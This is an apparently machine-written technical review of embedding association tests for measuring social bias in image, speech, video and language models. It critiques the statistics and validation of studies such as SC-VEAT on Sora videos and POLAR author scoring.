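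An image model produces a vector for a picture without any template, so the test can be applied to images directly. The Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), from 2021, replaces the words on all four lists with images. Steed and Caliskan provide code in *Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)* that runs it on two image models, SimCLR and iGPT. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) report in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* that images related to men were closer to images of careers, and images related to women were closer to images of family.

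A picture always contains more than the concept it stands for. A photograph of a nurse, for example, also shows a haircut, an age, a uniform and a background, which the word "nurse" does not specify. Any of these details can bring the image's embedding closer to one attribute set.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, allows a single test to mix images and words. It has one encoder for images and another for text, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. SC-WEAT can therefore use the cosine between a photograph of a face and the word "love" without any change to its formula. The cosines below are for an invented photograph.

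| Pleasant word | Cosine | Unpleasant word | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.24 | evil | 0.21 |
| peace | 0.22 | abuse | 0.20 |
| friend | 0.23 | murder | 0.22 |
| happy | 0.23 | ugly | 0.21 |

The averages are 0.23 and 0.21, so the association difference is 0.02. The standard deviation of all eight cosines is 0.0122 (dividing by N), and the score is 1.63 towards pleasant.

Both attribute sets should be of the same kind, whatever the target is. When they are, a large distance between pictures and words in the shared space lowers all eight cosines by about the same amount, which doesn't affect the SC-WEAT result. If one attribute set contained photographs and the other words, the shift would affect only one average and so change the result.

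Researchers can also use pictures as either the targets or the attributes. Wolfe and Caliskan used photographs as the attributes in their patriotism test, while Ghate and colleagues used them as the targets. The standard deviation in the effect size's denominator measures variation among words when a photograph is the target, but variation among pictures of different people when photographs are the attributes. The latter is a little closer to what Cohen intended.

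Photographs are also easier to collect than synonyms, so the attribute sets can be larger. With 100 pictures in each set, a score of 0.28 would be significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test, whereas with eight words in each set the score would have to reach 0.99. This assumes that the pictures are independent, which multiple photographs of the same few people would not be.

### Recordings

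Slaughter and co-authors extended the approach to speech models in 2023 with SpEAT, which Ono and colleagues list among the variants that depend on cosines. The test requires one vector per recording, but a speech model usually outputs a vector for every small fraction of a second, so even a short recording yields many.

Averaging the series is the obvious solution, but it discards the order of the sounds and weights each sound by its length. If a speaker pauses for a third of the recording, a third of the average comes from silence and background noise. Two groups of speakers could then get different scores because of how long they pause or how good their microphones are, even if the model had no association with the speakers themselves.

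A recording also combines a voice with a message. If one speaker reads a complaint and another reads a greeting, a valence score can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. Having every speaker read the same text removes this problem for the targets. The pleasant and unpleasant attribute recordings still have to differ, so the researcher must decide whether to vary the words, the tone of voice or both.

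### Videos from Sora

Sun and colleagues adapted the test to video to study Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video generator. They made 3,660 videos, in 122 sets of 30, by typing prompts into Sora by hand. The prompt for occupations, awards and social groups was "A video of the face of a/an ___ on a gray background". From each five-second video they took 20 frames, one every quarter of a second, and averaged the frames' CLIP image vectors.

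The averaging works because hardly anything moves in these videos. In a scene where people come and go, the average would blend them. The plain prompts also leave out some of what a model might associate with a job. When Sun and colleagues added "working" to the prompt, the videos were more strongly associated with men.

VEAT, the four-list version of the two video tests, gave familiar results for targets compared on pleasant and unpleasant videos. The effect sizes were 1.54 for flowers over insects, 1.18 for instruments over weapons, 1.13 for European Americans over African Americans and 1.07 for women over men. The difference between African American and European American women was only 0.24 and not significant. The video sets hold less independent information than their size suggests, because several videos come from each word. The 30 flower videos come from ten flower names, with three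 for each name, and the 30 videos of men in the test with gendered words come from five words, with six for each word.

The single-target version, SC-VEAT, compares one set of target videos, such as 30 videos of nurses, with 30 videos of men and 30 of women. According to the paper's text, the effect size is the average association difference divided by its standard deviation across the target videos. That would make it the one-sample effect size rather than the SC-WEAT score, so it would rise if a generator produced nearly identical target videos.

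The reported scores leave some doubt about which standard deviation SC-VEAT uses. Videos of lakes scored 0.47 for pleasantness and videos of war −0.93. If the paper's text is right, and the association differences of the 30 videos follow a bell curve, about a third of the lake videos lie closer to the unpleasant set and nearly a fifth of the war videos lie closer to the pleasant one. That's a lot of variation for videos from one prompt. Scores of this size would be less surprising if the standard deviation were calculated over the attribute videos, which range from "freedom" to "caress" and from "murder" to "stink". Sun and colleagues have released their code, so users should check which standard deviation it calculates before comparing SC-VEAT scores with anything else.

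The description of the significance test is also incomplete. The test permutes the items in the single target set, but reordering one set of videos does not change their average, so some further step must produce the p-values.

### What the video scores correlate with

Sun and colleagues compared the scores with three outside standards: 2024 US employment figures, the records of seven awards, and people's ratings of how pleasant ten kinds of image are. The intervals in the table are approximate and assume a random sample of items.

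| SC-VEAT score compared with | Items | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of workers who are men | 17 occupations | 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Percentage of workers who are White | 17 occupations | 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.94 |
| Percentage of laureates who are men | 7 awards | 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.98 |
| Percentage of laureates who are not Black | 7 awards | 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Human ratings of pleasantness | 10 image themes | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |

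The items were not a random sample, which inflates most of the correlations. For valence, Sun and colleagues chose five themes from the top of a rated image collection, including lakes and rainbows, and five from the bottom, including war and tumours, with none in between. Replacing the ratings with a label of pleasant or unpleasant still gives a correlation of 0.91 with the scores. Among the five unpleasant themes alone, the correlation between ratings and scores is 0.04. The video scores separate pleasant themes from unpleasant ones, but the result doesn't show that they can rank themes within either group.

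The correlation of 0.99 depends heavily on one award. Black people make up 11% of Nobel Peace Prize laureates, 3% of literature laureates, 1% of economics laureates and none of the laureates for the other four awards. The Peace Prize alone accounts for 78% of the variance in these percentages. Seven awards would be a small sample even if the percentages were evenly spread.

The employment results are stronger because the 17 occupations include some in the middle, such as scientists, of whom 48% are women. But ten of the 17 were chosen because people associate them with men or with women. Women hold 78% to 96% of the jobs in the occupations associated with women and 5% to 37% in those associated with men. This gap makes a high correlation easier to reach.

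A correlation also does not depend on where zero lies. Videos for five occupations associated with White people scored 0.93 on average towards European Americans, and those for five associated with Black people scored 0.27 in the same direction. The two groups are in the expected order, but all ten occupations scored towards European Americans. Peace Prize videos scored slightly towards women (−0.10) and also towards African Americans, although 83% of the laureates are men and 89% are not Black. An SC-VEAT score of zero therefore does not indicate equal numbers of men and women, or of Black and White people, in a job or in the videos.

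### Doctors who look like men

Sun and colleagues' scores failed to capture the strong male skew that human raters saw in videos of doctors, engineers and software developers. The raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos, but the reported scores for these occupations were between 0 and 0.5, which is small to medium by Cohen's benchmarks. An appendix gives doctors a score of −0.04, on the female side of zero.

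Suppose 28 of the 30 videos show men, and the association difference depends only on the person's gender and is equal in size but opposite in sign for men and women. The average difference is then 26/30 of that size, and the standard deviation across videos is about half that size, so the score should have been roughly 1.74. Taking the standard deviation over the attribute videos instead would change the expected score, but no choice of standard deviation can turn a positive average into −0.04, so the problem lies in the cosines.

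Sun and colleagues blame clothing and similar details. The attribute videos show the faces of men and women in ordinary clothes, while the doctors wear the clothes Sora generates for doctors. Both the face and the clothes contribute to the association difference. If the face adds 0.02 but a white coat subtracts 0.02 because it happens to resemble something more common in the videos of women, the score is zero even though almost every doctor is a man.

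They tested this by replacing the attribute videos of men and women with videos of male and female doctors, and the score for doctors rose above 0.8 (p < 0.01). Both attribute sets then contained the same kind of clothes, so they differed mostly in the faces, and the coat had little effect on the score. Pairing each female word with a male counterpart that differs only in gender is the same remedy. This result is the study's best argument for choosing attributes to match the target.

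Matching requires a separate pair of attribute sets for each occupation, so scores for doctors and engineers are no longer on the same scale. Counting is also a simpler and more accurate way than the embedding test to learn how many of the doctors in Sora's videos are men. The test is useful only when a rater can't see the association, such as a link between a group and pleasantness.

Sun and colleagues compared the scores with human counts, and the directions agreed for the occupations and awards with significant scores. The comparison excluded doctors because the test had wrongly given them a score close to zero. The scores also depend on a second model, CLIP, which has its own associations. If CLIP links glasses with men, the score for a video of a woman in glasses will shift towards the male side, whatever associations Sora has.

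Sun and colleagues tried to reduce bias by adding a sentence to the prompts that asked Sora for unbiased output free of stereotypes, in two versions that differed by one word. Scores moved towards women and African Americans for both the jobs and the awards. That brought the scores of jobs associated with men or White people closer to zero, but the Peace Prize's gender score went from −0.10 to −0.23 and −0.26 with the two versions, and janitors and postal workers moved from the European American side to the African American side. Sun and colleagues conclude that such prompts can make bias worse where a job is already associated with a marginalised group. The consistent direction is good evidence that the prompts shift scores the same way regardless of a job's starting score. It is harder to say whether a given job ended up more biased when zero doesn't mark a neutral point.

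They also made 30 videos with livelier prompts, such as a librarian eating lunch or a pilot talking to air traffic control, for four occupations and two awards. Three people judged each video. For the targets that had leaned towards European Americans, over 90% of the judgements agreed with the earlier scores, and the results for gender were also as expected. This supports the claim that Sora shows the same kinds of people in realistic scenes. It doesn't test whether averaged CLIP vectors would still work on such scenes, because people made the judgements.

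### Scoring the author of a text

The item tested can be something the model wasn't built to represent, such as an individual user. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) tests users by giving each one an invented word. A program turns the account name into a code such as "usr" followed by ten characters, adds the code to BERT's vocabulary and puts it at the start of every post by that user. It then continues BERT's usual training, in which the model learns to fill in hidden words. The user's code is hidden more often than other words, and an extra training term pulls its vector towards the average of the word vectors in the post. After training, the code's vector summarises how the user writes.

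POLAR then applies SC-WEAT, with the author's vector as the target and two lists of words or phrases as the attributes. If a word is split into several pieces, the program averages their vectors. All these vectors come from the model's input vocabulary, where each entry has one fixed vector, so they don't change with context.

Bento and colleagues test significance with the two-sided permutation test on each author's cosines, using 2,000 random reshuffles. They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the authors for each pair of lists. The permutation test suits a single target better than the tests in PsychWordVec or SC-VEAT.

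They first tried it on Twitter accounts, about half of them bots run by language models and half people. For each pair of lists, the table shows the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen person, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Pair of word lists | Separation of bots and people |
|---|---|
| Scams and finance, daily life | 0.961 |
| News style, personal experience | 0.950 |
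| Promotion, hedged opinions | 0.915 |
| Toxicity, civility | 0.868 |

A single score is thus enough to tell most bots from people, and combining all four scores did not improve the results. Subject matter and style separated bots from people better than rudeness did. The author vectors were trained without the labels. Bento and colleagues list three rival methods in their plan, including average toxicity, but report results only for POLAR, so it is unclear whether simpler measures would do as well.

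The second test used sentences by 2,082 authors on Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. A positive score means the author is closer to the first list.

| Pair of word lists | Average score | Authors with a significant score |
|---|---|---|
| Racial slurs, neutral terms | 1.33 | 100% |
| Gender slurs, respectful terms | 1.32 | 100% |
| Incel jargon, relationships | 1.23 | 100% |
| LGBTQ slurs, neutral terms | 0.71 | 100% |
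| Violence, peace | 0.26 | 0% |
| Toxicity, civility | 0.03 | 0% |
| Negative words, positive words | −0.78 | 100% |

The pattern in the last column looks more like the effect of a component that all the author vectors share, which can shift a whole population towards one list. Bento and colleagues instead take the results as evidence that the authors are closely aligned with hateful vocabulary. But on every pair of lists, either all 2,082 authors have a significant score or none has, even though the data contain only about five sentences per author. Real people would differ more, even on an extremist forum. It is also odd that every author lies significantly closer to positive words than to negative ones.

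Training could produce such a shared component, because it pulls each vector towards the average of ordinary words. Slurs and jargon may then appear closer to the authors because of how BERT splits words into pieces. Suppose these pieces have an average cosine of 0.30 with one another, and an author's vector points exactly along what they have in common. Its cosine is 0.55 with a single piece, 0.68 with an average of two pieces and 0.75 with an average of three, because averaging keeps the common part and cancels some of the rest. If the model splits slurs more often than neutral terms, every author will seem closer to the slurs. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple control would be to assign the forum's sentences to authors at random, train again and check whether all the authors still score above 1.

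The Twitter result is much less vulnerable to this problem because it compares bots with people, and a component that all accounts share adds roughly the same amount to both. POLAR is therefore more convincing for ranking authors within one trained model than for determining where any of them stands relative to zero.

Bento and colleagues justify their choice of lists by saying that the two lists in each pair are well separated, citing cosines between their average vectors of 0.74 to 0.86 on Twitter and 0.78 to 0.87 on Stormfront. Cosines this high mean the opposite, that the vectors are close together, at angles of only about 30 to 42 degrees. Lists that share a large component can still give a useful difference, but these cosines are not evidence that these lists do.

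They also recalculated some Stormfront authors' scores after each successive post and saw them drift towards the slurs. They suggest this drift could be an early warning of radicalisation. But the plot shows the authors who drifted fastest, and an author's vector has to move from its starting point towards its trained position as posts accumulate, even if the person's views stay the same. Before anyone used such a score to flag a real person, researchers would need to show that it stays steady for authors who don't become more extreme.

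## What the scores have been shown to predict

SC-WEAT scores have correlated with employment figures, census records and people's ratings of words. Researchers disagree about whether they also correlate with how models behave. The answer depends largely on whether a system uses the embedding unchanged or is trained further first.

### Jobs and first names

For the WEFAT on occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which arranges occupations in a hierarchy and gives the number of workers and the percentage of women for most of them. The researchers shortened multi-word titles to single words for broader categories, dropped titles they couldn't shorten this way, and calculated the percentage of women for each word. They then tested the fifty "most relevant" occupations but did not explain what made an occupation relevant. The list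 includes "plumber" and "nurse" but also general words such as "worker", "specialist" and "officer", which cover many different jobs.

The gender scores of these words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation (p < 10⁻¹⁸). If the fifty occupations were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.83 to 0.94.

The second test used 1990 census data and fifty first names shared by American men and women. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues divided names into ten bands by the percentage of women among the people with each name, and took the most popular names in each band. To remove names that are also ordinary words, they used a program that measured how far each name's vector was from the average name vector and discarded the farthest 20%. The correlation was 0.84, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.91. They suggest that it was lower than for jobs because the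 census data were old.

Choosing names from every band made this test harder. Most first names belong overwhelmingly to one gender, so a random sample would have clustered near 0% and 100%, and a good result would only have required separating two groups. Because the percentages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is about 29 points. With a correlation of 0.84, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.84²), or 0.54, times that, which is about 16 points. If the regression predicts that 50% of the people with a name are women, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

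Neither result shows that the scores measure facts rather than stereotypes. People write "she" near "nurse" both because most nurses are women and because they expect nurses to be women. Separating these two causes would require occupations about which the stereotype is wrong. The correlation can also be lower than 0.90. Valentini and colleagues got about 0.70 for occupations with GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The high correlations for Sora's videos come from at most 17 items each.

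### Ratings of pleasantness

The evidence is about as strong for valence. Toney and Caliskan's ValNorm scores 399 words against pleasant and unpleasant words, and the scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings collected by psychologists. The valence of ordinary words was consistent across embedding algorithms, languages and historical periods, while social biases varied. The correlation shows that the formula works for a property on which people largely agree, but the variation in social biases is a reason not to treat it as validation of gender or race scores.

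In VAST, Wolfe and Caliskan compared valence scores from GPT-2 with the same kind of ratings. In layer 11, the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.77 depending on the type of sentence around the word, compared with 0.32 in the uncorrected top layer. Scores for words that GPT-2 breaks into pieces correlated less well with the ratings, at 0.46 in layer 8. A researcher who uses SC-WEAT on a language model therefore can't rely on ValNorm's result for static embeddings, and should first check scores from the chosen layer and sentence against ratings.

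Caliskan and colleagues also compared the gender scores of nearly 20,000 English words with human ratings of valence, arousal (how active or passive a word is) and dominance (how much control it conveys). A positive rank correlation in the table means that words with higher ratings tend to lean female.

| Rating | GloVe, all words | GloVe, scores beyond 0.80 | fastText, all words | fastText, scores beyond 0.80 |
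|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Arousal | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Dominance | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

With so many words, even the correlation of 0.07 is highly statistically significant, but these correlations are weak. The strongest correlation for all words, −0.20, accounts for 4% of the variance in ranks.

Caliskan and colleagues point out that several of the correlations are higher among strongly gendered words. Some of that increase comes from dropping the words with scores near zero, which widens the spread of the remaining scores and raises a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. The counts for GloVe's 100,000 most frequent words fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the rated words have a similar spread, keeping only scores beyond 0.80 would turn a correlation of −0.20 into about −0.32.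 The observed correlation of −0.28 is therefore not evidence of a stronger link.

### Counting a whole vocabulary

The best-known result of the 2022 study is a count of female-leaning and male-leaning words, which does not compare the scores with any outside standard. Caliskan and colleagues scored the most frequent words in GloVe and in fastText, an embedding that builds word vectors partly from strings of letters. Each cell in the table gives the number of female-leaning words, then the number of male-leaning words.

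| Most frequent words | Any score | Beyond 0.20 | Beyond 0.50 | Beyond 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 | 7 / 93 | 2 / 75 | 1 / 15 | 1 / 6 |
| GloVe, 1,000 | 226 / 774 | 117 / 578 | 37 / 178 | 17 / 49 |
| GloVe, 10,000 | 3,503 / 6,497 | 2,343 / 5,008 | 1,229 / 2,686 | 611 / 1,187 |
| GloVe, 100,000 | 45,033 / 54,967 | 34,170 / 43,568 | 20,671 / 27,272 | 11,373 / 14,369 |
| fastText, 100 | 17 / 83 | 4 / 44 | 1 / 8 | 1 / 4 |
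| fastText, 1,000 | 349 / 651 | 182 / 411 | 73 / 137 | 27 / 39 |
| fastText, 10,000 | 4,236 / 5,764 | 2,844 / 4,164 | 1,399 / 2,139 | 683 / 922 |
| fastText, 100,000 | 43,397 / 56,603 | 32,945 / 45,069 | 20,516 / 28,563 | 12,178 / 15,398 |

In GloVe, 77% of the top 1,000 words, 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000 lean male. Caliskan and colleagues call this direct evidence of a "masculine default" in English on the internet. (For the last cell of the table, they print a male share of 66%, but the counts give 56%.)

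Of the 1,000 most common words in GloVe, 774 lean male, but 596 of those score below 0.50. If a set of words with this spread were evenly balanced, shifting every score toward male by roughly 0.2 would make 77% of the words lean male. Word frequency alone can produce such a shift, as can a component that all the word vectors share, so the counts are weaker evidence of a masculine default than they seem.

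Caliskan and colleagues describe fastText as less biased and suggest that the representation of women improved between the 2014 and 2017 web crawls. fastText has the smaller male majority for the top 10,000 words and fewer, but the larger one for the top 100,000 (57% compared with 55%). The two embeddings also come from different algorithms, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the three years between the crawls.

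The findings about particular kinds of words need a baseline too. Among 965 words related to large technology companies, 62% lean male, which Caliskan and colleagues present as evidence of bias in that field. But 65% of GloVe's top 10,000 words also lean male. In GloVe, half of the technology words have a male score of at least 0.20 and 24% have a female score that large, compared with 50% and 23% of the top 10,000. By this comparison, technology words are no more male-leaning than other common words. The evidence is stronger in fastText, where 19% of the technology words have a large male score and 9% a large female one, compared with 15% and 12% of the top 100,000.

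Results for parts of speech also vary between embeddings. In GloVe, the 10,000 most frequent female-leaning words include 857 adjectives, while the 10,000 most frequent male-leaning words include 495. The gap is much smaller in fastText, at 570 and 524. Female-leaning words include more verbs than male-leaning words in GloVe (769 to 594) but fewer in fastText (482 to 613).

Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the senses of a word such as "Apple" without the original training text. They studied only women and men because embeddings represent other gender identities less accurately.

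### Does a biased embedding make a biased system?

Much of the interest in embedding tests comes from the assumption that a biased embedding leads to biased behaviour in systems built on it. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this using the four-list WEAT and two applications: English coreference resolution, in which a system works out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets.

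The researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, measured each with WEAT, and trained an application on it, keeping the word vectors fixed. They then measured how much the application's accuracy differed between groups. For example, a coreference system might make more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does. To get more data points, they made the embeddings more or less biased and repeated the process. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or broke stereotypes. The other moved selected pairs of word vectors closer together or further apart after training.

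Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no relationship between WEAT scores and performance gaps that held across their experiments. In coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation between WEAT and the accuracy gaps for word2vec but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets that the system catches) was positive when they altered the finished vectors and negative when they altered the text. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants. They conclude that WEAT is still useful for describing bias in human texts but should not be used to judge whether a system has become fairer.

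One objection is that the comparison often paired measures of different biases. WEAT's lists of career, family, science and arts words suit a coreference test about jobs, where the correlation was clearest, but have little to do with abusive tweets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists drawn from the applications' own data. It found moderate to high correlations for some measures of application bias and little or none for others, so mismatched lists explain only part of the failure.

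WEFAT compares targets, such as "nurse" and "plumber", within one embedding, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared versions of an embedding with one another. A measure can order words correctly within every embedding and still not show which embedding will produce the more biased system.

### Retrieval from the same vectors

The most favorable result for the single-target score comes from the 2025 retrieval study by Ghate and colleagues, who applied SC-EAT to two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another model that links images and text. In one experiment, they scored each photograph of a face against the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words in a lexicon of about 20,000 words that people had rated. They put the words into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy." They had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to the photograph and averaged the ratings of the words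 in them.

The rank correlation between the scores and these averages was 0.81 over the three models and six groups of people. The average correlation was 0.83 over 114 analyses from all eight experiments, which also covered retrieval of images from text and the share of retrieved items about each group. The lowest reported correlations include 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, both in BLIP-2. In a baseline test of valence without social groups, the correlation was 0.88 for the larger CLIP model and 0.80 for the smaller one.

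A high correlation is much less surprising here than in the tests of trained applications, because the model retrieves sentences by their closeness to the photograph in the same space that SC-EAT measures. If a photograph has higher cosines with positive words than with negative ones, it will score as pleasant, and the model will tend to retrieve positive sentences for it. Ghate and colleagues argue that the relationship isn't trivial, since it varies between groups. That is fair, because 50 words at the extremes of a lexicon may not represent the 500 nearest ones. But the study is closer to a check that two summaries of the same cosines agree than to a prediction of a separate outcome.

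Ghate and colleagues calculated each correlation within a single group, for example across 1,000 photographs of Black women, many of them blends of other photographs, so the correlations also don't measure differences between groups. A high correlation means that images in a group that score as less pleasant tend to retrieve less pleasant sentences. That could happen even if the model treated all six groups alike. Showing that a bias against Black women carries over into retrieval would require comparing the groups' averages.

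The reported average valence scores are −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for White men and White women, and 1.21 for Asian women. These are z-scores, which place the groups relative to one another. They would be the same if all the original differences were a tenth as large, so they show which group has the least pleasant score but not how unpleasant that score is.

### Accuracy is not bias

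Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 four-list tests on each of 131 CLIP models. "Downstream performance" in the title means accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. They did not measure whether the models' outputs were biased.

More accurate models more strongly associated flowers, rather than insects, with pleasantness. The correlation between accuracy and this association ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, depending on whether the test used images, text or both. For instruments and weapons, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The results for people were mixed. Race correlated with accuracy at 0.35 when all the items were images, but most other correlations for race and age were not significant. The correlations for gender were −0.51 and −0.27 in two of the combinations,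 so more accurate models associated men more strongly with pleasantness. The clear results are for associations that nearly everyone shares, which suggests that better models learn these associations better. The results are not evidence that a higher race or gender score makes a model behave worse.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured biased outputs from systems built on CLIP. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy, connected each to the same language model, and trained the connection to caption images and answer questions about them. They measured CLIP's bias from its retrieval results rather than with SC-EAT. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this training was significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

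With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. Its result shows only that any effect is too weak or inconsistent to appear in a sample this small, so bias may still carry over.

Ramos and colleagues propose that training pulls all the CLIP models towards the space of the shared language model, which erases their differences. As evidence, they listed the cosines between all pairs of test images in each model, then computed the cosine between the lists for each pair of models. The average cosine between lists rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after. However, this measure can't distinguish models becoming more alike from images crowding together within each model. If nearly all the image cosines in two models are around 0.9, their lists will have a cosine close to 1 even if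 the most similar pairs of images differ between the models. Correlating the lists would be a better test.

They also found that the choice of images affects which model looks biased. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole dataset showed the most gender bias on pictures with guitars. A single score for a model may therefore predict its behaviour poorly on one type of input, even if the model isn't trained further.

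| Study | Measure of the embedding | Outcome | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Four-list WEAT | Gaps in accuracy between groups | Yes | No reliable correlation |
| Ghate and colleagues, retrieval | SC-EAT | Content of retrieved items | No | Average correlation of 0.83 |
| Ghate and colleagues, 131 models | Four-list tests | Accuracy on 35 tasks | No | Significant correlations from −0.51 to 0.82 |
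| Ramos and colleagues | Retrieval bias | Bias in captions and answers | Yes | None of 28 correlations significant |

The results contradict each other less than the titles suggest. Only the retrieval study used the single-target score, and its outcome was computed from the same cosines as the score. The two studies that trained a system on top of the embedding found no reliable link. Researchers still cite the work as if the results all agreed. In 2026, Ono and colleagues wrote of "growing evidence" that such biases spread to a model's behaviour, and included the correlation with task performance in that evidence.

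### Order and size

Even the strongest of these correlations does not fully support the usual reading of an SC-WEAT score. Pearson's correlation measures how closely points lie to a straight line, so it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. The table shows this for four invented occupations.

| Share of women | Score | Score divided by 10 | Score plus 0.8 |
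|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.9 | −0.09 | −0.1 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 60% | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1.9 |

All three sets of scores correlate with the share of women at 0.90, as in the WEFAT study. By Cohen's benchmarks, the first set contains two large associations and the second contains none, not even a small one. In the third, the occupation that is 40% women has a large female association. The WEFAT result would support all three sets equally well, so it can't justify calling a score of 0.80 large or treating zero as neutral.

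It supports the order of the scores and, roughly, their spacing, since equal differences in score correspond to similar differences in the percentage of women. The rank correlations that Ghate and colleagues used support only the order.

The evidence that the order of the scores is meaningful also applies only to the kind of comparison each study made. The WEFAT results support ranking occupations within one embedding using one pair of gender lists, but not ranking two embeddings by the average score of their occupations, or deciding whether "nurse" is more strongly associated with a gender than some name is with a race.

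The scores would have to be calibrated to give the labels a meaning. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues fitted a regression line but reported only how well it fitted. With its slope and intercept, a reader could convert a score of 0.80 into a percentage of women and find the score that corresponds to an even split. Names would need a separate line, and a score of 0.80 might correspond to quite different percentages for a name and for a job.
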